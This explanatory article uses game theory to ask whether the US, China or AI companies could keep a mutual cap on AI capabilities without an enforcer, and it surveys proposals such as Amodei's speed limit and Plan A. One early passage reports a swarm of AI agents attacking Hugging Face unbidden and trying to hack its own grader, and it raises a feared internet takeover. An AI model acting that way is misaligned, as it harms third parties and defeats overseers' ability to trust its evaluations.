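# When would rivals keep a mutual cap on AI capabilities without an outside enforcer?

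## What is a capability cap, and when does it enforce itself?

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve. The parties could be states, above all the United States and China, or the companies that build the most advanced systems. In September 2026, the heads of three competing companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, all said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Any of them could have slowed down alone, but each had reason to expect that the others would then pull ahead.

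Governments face the same problem, but no court or police force can hold the US and China to an agreement the way a court might hold a company to a contract. A cap between them would therefore last only while each preferred keeping it to breaking it.

### The forms a cap can take

A ceiling fixes a level of capability that no party may exceed, though the parties may agree to raise it later. A speed limit restricts the rate of improvement without setting a final level. A temporary pause stops development for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. A ban forbids a class of system indefinitely. The form of the cap affects both what a party gives up by complying and what its rival has to monitor. A government needs to know how strong the other side's best unreleased model is to check a ceiling, and may also need to know how a company uses its models internally to check a speed limit.

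The best-known proposal for a speed limit is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which can accelerate progress. He wrote that it had begun across the industry that summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. He had not favored a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he argued that an extra year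 or two would now be worth having.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check what it does. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this coordination difficult. Third, the US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China.

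ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He thought the speed limit was worth attempting because a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage, and the slowdown might add a lot of safety. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

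Between states, this speed limit remains a proposal, but it has gone a little further within the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) asked for speed limits in American law and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September, which Mascellino (2026) summarizes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to that summary, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but includes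 no speed limit.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged the 14 days almost worthless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. His complaint points to a trade-off, because a limit that requires its parties to give up very little is easy to keep but may achieve very little for the same reason.

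Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines a ceiling with a pause. In the group's *AI 2040*, the US and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (July 2026).

Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanics most clearly in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centers that the other side may inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, development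 pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts until about 2040, while AIs of that level work on how to make stronger ones safe.

The ceiling moves because the group doubts a fixed one would last. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia, which lapsed after a few decades, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He adds that a cheater who hid the missing 1.5% of chips might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. He also says that better chips and methods would eventually make it possible to train dangerous systems in small, easily hidden facilities.

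The group behind Plan A recommends it but gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized a discussion of the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry the plan out. On December 1, 2026, one of his co-authors was still pressing for talks to begin. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, so an American slowdown alone could not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about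 whether a deal with China could be reached and would hold.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As the magazine Reason described it in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It has not become law. Even if it did, it would bind developers under American jurisdiction but not China's developers, so it would not create a mutual cap on its own.

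The international counterpart is a complete halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S and has some sympathy for. According to passages quoted in an outside digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the group would prefer the halt if the deal looked stable and building stronger AIs early on would do little for safety, and Plan A if the deal looked shaky and those AIs would help. The group thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Its choice between the two plans therefore depends on a guess about how long rivals would keep their word.

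### What the United States and China have agreed

No capability cap between states is in force as of early December 2026. The US and China have a channel for talking about AI and an understanding about its military use.

The channel dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, when the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. Some people compared the line to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Both official texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they use different names for the subject. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI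 of every kind, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". In a post quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried a statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. Bessent then said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans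 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

This kind of understanding restricts what armed forces do with AI, but both countries may still make their systems as capable as they can. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

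Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps at most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe and have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition. Trump expressed the competitive motive in September when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

### Agreements that no court upholds

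When a supplier fails to deliver, the buyer can sue. If a judge finds that the supplier broke the contract, the judge works out what the buyer lost and orders the supplier to pay, and the state enforces the order. The buyer and supplier can do business even if they don't much like or trust each other, because a third party makes cheating expensive.

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser analyzed agreements that have no outside enforcer and continue only while each party believes it is better off continuing than stopping. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred. A party that finds one can only end the agreement, so the only penalty is the loss of future benefits. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside authority to compel it.

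Scott Barrett applied the idea to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Countries that cut pollution bear the cost but share the benefit with everyone, so each is tempted to let the others do the cutting. Barrett counted a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, a treaty could keep many countries as members only where full cooperation would have been little better than having no treaty. Häggström's complaint about the 14 days is similar, but arms and pollution differ in many ways, so Barrett's result does not automatically apply to arms.

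Part of Amodei's plan avoids this problem. If Congress wrote a speed limit into law, American courts could enforce it on American companies. But a promise between companies that isn't backed by law would have to enforce itself, and so would any promise by the US government to China.

Plan A proposes a deal meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat as hard as it can, so it relies heavily on inspection. But an inspector who finds a hidden data center can only report it. The other government must then have a way to respond and be willing to use it. In Plan A, that response is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centers in Canada and the US would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapses, each country is expected to destroy its own chips before the other can seize them.

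### The game in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem more exact. Suppose two rivals have agreed to a cap. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep the cap or breach it. A breach is any development beyond the cap, open or secret. The two decisions can produce four results, and each rival's payoff from a result is a number that expresses how much that rival values it.

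| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Party keeps the cap** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Party breaches** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

C is the payoff to each party when both keep the cap, and T is the payoff to a party that breaches alone. R is the payoff to each when both race, and S is the payoff to a party that keeps the cap while its rival breaches. (Many textbooks instead use R for the reward of cooperation.) The numbers are illustrative and come from a model of how rivals respond to a breach. Nobody has measured what a cap is worth to the US or China, and the two are unlikely to value it identically. The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the four payoffs and the distances between them matter.

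If the rival keeps the cap, a party gets 3.2 by breaching and 2.5 by keeping it, so breaching gains 0.7. If the rival breaches, the party gets 1.0 by breaching too and 0.6 by keeping the cap, so breaching gains 0.4. Each party therefore does better by breaching, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. A game with payoffs in this order, T above C above R above S, is a prisoner's dilemma.

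The race in this example is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A party that stopped racing by itself would see its payoff drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either party could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. A cap is self-enforcing when keeping it is a Nash equilibrium, so with these payoffs and a single decision, this cap is not self-enforcing. Signing an agreement would not change that, because the payoffs would stay the same.

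A court would change these payoffs. When one side breaches the cap, the other side's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6, a loss of 1.9. Ordinary damages would make the breacher pay that amount, leaving it with 3.2 minus 1.9, or 1.3, instead of the 2.5 it would get by keeping the cap. Without a court, rivals need another way to impose a loss on the breacher greater than the 0.7 it gains.

The rivals may have misread the payoffs. A race that might end in catastrophe for everybody is worth less to the winner too. If that risk pushes the payoff from breaching the cap (T) below the payoff from mutual restraint (C), keeping the cap becomes the best reply to a rival who keeps it. The rivals may also face the choice repeatedly. Suppose there are two rounds and a breach in the first leads to a race in the second. The breacher gets 3.2 and then 1.0, a total of 4.2, while two rounds of restraint would have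 brought 5.0. This assumes that the cap would have held in the second round. If both sides know that the second round is the last, each can again gain 0.7 by breaching, with no later round in which to lose it. The argument therefore needs a future with no known end.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That would be false for two self-interested states playing a game with the payoffs above only once. It can be true if the real payoffs are ordered differently, or if a breach has later consequences.

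Whether a cap would hold therefore depends on facts that the four numbers leave out, such as how the danger of a race changes the payoffs, how much a side gains by breaching first, and whether its rival would notice in time and have a response it was willing to use. Unused computing power and know-how may accumulate while the cap is in place, and governments may care too little about later years. More parties can join or refuse to join. The parties also need a limit that they can all recognize and that does not gradually loosen while everyone still claims to keep it.

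## Is capping a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The rivals in the earlier example were in a prisoner's dilemma because each gained more from breaching alone (T) than from mutual restraint (C). If C is greater than T, they are in an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each prefers to keep the cap if it is confident enough that the other will.

### The argument that a cap must fail

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful". A government would accept limits on AI only if it took superintelligence very seriously, but it would then also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. The same beliefs therefore make both a cap and a breach attractive. Each side knows that the other can reason this way, so each must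 fear a breakout, a breach that changes who holds the advantage before others respond.

Aschenbrenner thinks arms control can sometimes work. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overturn the balance with a crash program. If both had given up all their nuclear weapons, whoever secretly rebuilt first could have dominated the other. He thinks AI resembles this hypothetical case because a lead of only a few months might be decisive.

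Hunter Ash made a related argument in a tweet quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (ikaxas, 2026). A country can deter an attack with nuclear weapons it never uses, but Ash argued that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that keeps the cap therefore has nothing to fire back with when its rival breaches it, and once the rival's system works, it is too late for the state to start building its own. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

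T, the payoff for breaching while the rival keeps the cap, is very high, and S, the payoff for keeping the cap while the rival breaches, is very low, so even a government that sincerely wanted both sides to stop would breach. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China, in which both end up sabotaging each other.

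### How the risk of catastrophe changes the payoffs

The argument covers what one side gains by breaking the cap and what its rival loses. It leaves out the chance that the side breaking the cap loses control of the AI it builds, which would be a disaster for that side too. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish developer. The pseudonymous ikaxas, a philosophy teacher, turned the same idea into a small model.

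Suppose winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W and a catastrophe is worth −D. Whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. The four payoffs are then:

- C = 0, because nobody builds and nothing changes.
- T = (1 − p)W − pD, because the lone breacher either wins or causes a catastrophe.
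- R = −pD, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out and leave only the risk.
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD, because the party that kept the cap either loses or suffers the rival's catastrophe.

If the rival complies, keeping the cap beats breaching when C is above T, which means pD > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and an assurance game when p is above it. The rest of the payoff ranking stays the same, since C is above R whenever there is any risk and R is above S unless catastrophe is certain.

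The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. That seems implausible to ikaxas, because the catastrophe would probably include human extinction. The table below sets W at 1 and D at 9.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | C | T | R | S | Game |
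|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Assurance game |

How bad it would be to lose has no effect on the threshold. C and T both apply when the rival keeps the cap, so a party choosing between them is in no danger of losing to that rival. The severity of losing therefore can't alone turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

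### How much trust an assurance game needs

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in an assurance game. At a 12% risk, a party that knows its rival is racing gets −1.08 by racing too and −1.96 by keeping the cap. Two governments that both prefer the cap could therefore race because each fears the other will.

Let q be the probability that the rival complies. A breach improves a party's competitive position by (1 − p)W in either case, because it turns a standstill into a win or a defeat into an even contest. It adds a risk of catastrophe, at an expected cost of pD, only if the rival would have complied. If the rival is building anyway, that risk already exists. Keeping the cap therefore pays when q × pD is at least (1 − p)W, or

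q ≥ (1 − p)W / (pD).

With D = 9W, a party needs to be 81% confident that its rival will keep the cap at p = 0.12, and 44% confident at p = 0.20. At the 10% threshold it would need to be certain, so a risk estimate just above the threshold does little to sustain a cap. The best-known estimates are close to that threshold. ikaxas notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Someone who believed 10% and set D at 9W would breach the cap if they had any doubt that the other side would comply.

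The same calculation works for any assurance game:

q ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

R − S is what a party loses by keeping the cap when its rival breaches, and C − T is what it gives up by breaching when its rival complies. The harm from losing the race matters here because it lowers S. If that harm were 3W instead of W, the required confidence would rise from 81% to 90% at a 12% risk, and from 44% to 62% at a 20% risk. Aschenbrenner and Ash may be wrong about which game the rivals are playing, but if they are right to fear coming second, a cap is still much harder to sustain.

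Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the assurance game by a different route in *The Manhattan Trap*, calling it a "trust dilemma". They accept the assumptions used to justify a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that if a project could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. A system that strong would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home. States that care about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

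Katzke and Futerman set the payoffs at 10 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for breaching alone (T), 1 for a race (R) and 0 for restraint while the rival breaches (S), so the formula gives a required confidence of only 11%. (The paper's table swaps T and S, which contradicts its text.) They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the gap that matters is between mutual restraint and breaching alone. If T were 9, restraint would still beat a race by just as much, yet the required confidence would rise to 50%. They also suggest that two states might trust each other enough if each showed that it was rational, because each would see that the other had no reason to breach. That is too hopeful, since a rational state that expects a race will race.

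Another of their examples is a better guide. In it, the US believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The US therefore builds, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. If inspections brought the chance that China would build it below 10%, the same cautious government would hold back.

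### When the cap only slows development

The arithmetic is simple for a mutual halt, but many proposals, including Amodei's, would only slow development. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. Each team chose once how much safety to give up for speed, and the most dangerous races were between hostile teams that knew a lot about each other's progress. The model treated a catastrophe as no worse than losing to a completely hostile rival, which left little room for the fear of catastrophe to outweigh the fear of defeat. Later authors changed that assumption.

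*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Whatever they choose, exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks, so the baseline pace is closer to a speed limit than to a halt. The country that develops AGI receives A and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of developing it if they move at the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

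Accelerating alone thus raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and an assurance game if it is less. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. If c is 1, then T is 7, C is 6, R is 5 and S is 3, so both countries accelerate. If c is 3, then C is 6, T is 5, R is 3 and S is 1, and the slower pace can hold if each country is at least 67% confident that the other will keep to it.

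The RAND team found the condition under which the AGI race would be a prisoner's dilemma. They did not estimate whether the US and China meet it, so the paper does not show that the race is one, despite its title. Negotiators could reduce the temptation to speed up with a deal that promised the loser a larger share of the benefits, which would raise B.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. One side still eventually wins safely during a "pause", so this too is closer to slow and careful development. Between complete enemies, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A catastrophe reduces both sides' payoffs by an amount that can be much greater than 1, which the 2016 model did not allow.

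Take two evenly matched rivals and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the authors plot. A side that races alone then wins 82% of the time. Working through their formulas gives three results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both sides race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the authors call the Trust world.
- If it costs more than 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does.

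The lower threshold is slightly easier to meet than the one in ikaxas's model. A catastrophe must be about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good, with both measured against the payoff of a mutual pause, while ikaxas's formula gives 5.7 at the same 15% risk. The thresholds differ because the lone racer wins 82% of the time in this model, rather than always winning as in ikaxas's.

If the uncertainty doubles, the lone racer wins only 68% of the time. Cutting corners then buys less, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also helps. When the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. (When one side is well ahead, the model also has a region where the leader pauses and the laggard races.)

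These results refute the claim that a pause is always against a state's interest. They are less informative about whether a pause is in any state's interest today, because that depends on how much worse than defeat a government believes a catastrophe would be. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the same work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

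### Chicken, deadlock and harmony

A modest change in one payoff can turn the same AI race from one game into another, although writers often match each kind of situation to a single game. For example, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI safety, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

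| Game | Order of payoffs | A party's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Breach, whatever the rival does |
| Assurance game | C > T > R > S | Do what the rival does |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | Do the opposite of what the rival does |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | Breach, and both prefer the race to the cap |
| Harmony | C > T > S > R | Keep the cap, whatever the rival does |

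Chicken arises when each side gains by breaching alone but finds a mutual race worse than losing. ikaxas's model excludes this because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that one developer working alone has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but two racing each other have a 20% chance. With W at 1 and D at 9, T is 0.50, C is 0, S is −1.40 and R is −1.80. Each side would then want to breach first and leave the other to back down, so neither the cap nor the race is stable. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, but they also assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger, an assumption they list as worth changing.

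At higher levels of risk, the same change produces harmony. If each side's project carried an independent 12% chance of catastrophe, the chance in a mutual race would be 22.6%. C would be 0, T −0.20, S −1.96 and R −2.03, so a party would keep the cap even if it knew that its rival had broken it. In a reply to a reader, ikaxas agreed that harmony could cover the whole upper range of risk if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. How much trust a cap needs may therefore depend on the technical question of whether the loser's unfinished project would still be dangerous after the other side had won.

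Deadlock is the worst case for a cap, because neither side wants one. Suppose losing is only half as bad as winning is good, perhaps because the winner's technology soon spreads. With a 1% risk and D still at 9, T is 0.90, R is 0.16, C is 0 and S is −0.59. Both sides prefer the race (R) to mutual restraint (C), and inspection or trust would not change that.

Rival companies could easily earn more by racing than by keeping a cap, even if they trusted each other completely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose a joint race would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development.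 Keeping pace with safety research would then raise profits by 2% a year, so both firms would earn more by racing unless the race added a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 2% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk. Roussel and colleagues found the same sequence for evenly matched states, although their states choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to each other continuously. This agreement suggests that the assurance game at intermediate risk does not depend on one particular set of payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, but note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

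### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Governments act on the risk they perceive, not the true risk, so one side's optimism can be enough to break a cap that the other side wants. Suppose the US believes that building superintelligence carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, China believes the risk is 20%, and both consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. The US is then in a prisoner's dilemma and gains 0.50 by breaching a cap that China keeps. China is in an assurance game and would keep the cap if it were at least 44% confident that the US would too. But if China knows what the US believes, it expects a breach and races as well.

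A cap can also fail because the rivals misjudge each other. If both governments privately put the risk at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, each expects the other to break the cap, so both race. Each would need to convince the other that it was frightened, which is difficult when either might exaggerate its fears to make the other slow down.

The US and China seem to see the race differently. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended racing to AGI with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the US against provoking a race that everyone could lose. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about using AI widely than about building the most advanced models.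 If so, China may value winning the race less than the US does, which would lower its threshold for preferring a cap. Xi has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but that remark is weak evidence of what he would give up to avoid it.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence that governments are close to the threshold, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. Official concern can also be reversed. One of the paper's examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January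 2025.

Decision-makers may also value the outcomes differently than their countries do. One reader told ikaxas that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed this would value winning more and would need to see a greater risk before preferring a cap. ikaxas doubted that government leaders think this way yet but said the heads of AI companies might.

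It is also unclear how closely people in a race respond to the size of a risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 300 participants, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind.

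The danger in this game fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis, and volunteers playing a short game are a poor stand-in for governments. Still, the pattern fits an assurance game, where the best choice depends on what the other side seems likely to do. If governments behave at all similarly, letting each see that the other is complying may help a cap more than convincing them that the danger is greater.

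## What does a side gain by breaching first, and does it matter who is ahead?

In the running example, a party gains 0.7 by breaching a cap that its rival keeps (T = 3.2 against C = 2.5). This first-mover advantage depends on how large a lead the breach produces, how long the lead lasts and whether it brings military, economic or political control. It also depends on how likely the breacher is to lose control of its own system.

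In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and complete strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries keep the cap, or both race, each can expect half of the control. A country that breaches alone and succeeds gets all of it. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both keep the cap, 20% if one breaches and 40% if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

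The breacher therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and each party to an intact cap gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, so a side gains 0.7 by breaching. Taking the other half of the control raises its payoff by 1.6, allowing for the 20% chance of catastrophe. The extra risk lowers it by 0.3 and the extra development by 0.6.

A modest change in these assumptions can remove the temptation. If a successful breach brought three quarters of the control instead of all of it, T would be 2.4, just below C. T would also fall below C if breaching alone carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe. These thresholds, like the payoffs, are only illustrative.

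A breach can also fail, because the rival notices in time or the lead turns out to be worth little. Suppose a breach yields 3.2 with probability w and otherwise leads to an open race worth 1.0. Its expected payoff is 3.2w + 1.0(1 − w), which exceeds 2.5 only if w is above about 0.68. In general, breaching pays only if

w > (C − R) / (T − R).

A party that thought its breach had an even chance of success would keep this cap. But the threshold drops quickly as the prize grows, to 0.30 if T is 6 and 0.15 if T is 11. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world are in effect assuming a very large T, so they expect rivals to gamble on a small chance of success. The threshold is also lower if an open race is tolerable, falling to 0.42 when T is 3.2 and R is 2.

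### Would a lead of a few months be decisive?

Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, thinks a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) contrasts this with the Cold War, when the US could have answered a Soviet lead in long-range missiles by building its own faster. With recursive self-improvement, the leading country's AI may also improve faster.

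In Gan's model, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as AI advances, because stronger AI speeds up research. The model measures progress on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed the whole scale takes 18 months, but the second half takes only about three. A rival that stays six months behind is 0.06 behind on the scale when the leader is at 0, and about 0.71 behind when the leader reaches 1. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

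It is less clear how such a lead would become power over a rival. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that powerful AI would be like adding a country of 10 million people who could all win Nobel Prizes in any field. In his September essay he wrote that Chinese projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly out of a similar concern that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

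*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds his military claim "more asserted than demonstrated". One country may have the best model while another has more robots, better cyber defenses or more AI in its factories. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. Software that could attack American weapons and infrastructure without the US being able to detect or counter it would give China a serious advantage, but only if it worked reliably outside tests and the advantage lasted beyond the next model release. Besides AI, drones require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units able to move them to the fighting.

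These are good reasons to doubt that a better model would quickly produce a larger army. They matter less for cyberattacks, because a country that could disable its rival's networks wouldn't need to build factories first.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China would keep control of its AI. This is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and could dominate democracies if they kept it. But Amodei gives no probability for either outcome, and the value of a breach depends heavily on both probabilities.

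Leads also shrink as methods spread. In Gan's main scenario, a follower closes about 11% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81% of its early progress. Gan inferred both figures from an assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring them.

The same dependence limits what a follower can gain by breaching. Suppose it develops secretly from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds. It passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months, but then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Once the pause ends, the leader overtakes it and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The breach would be decisive only if the follower could use its lead before the leader caught up.

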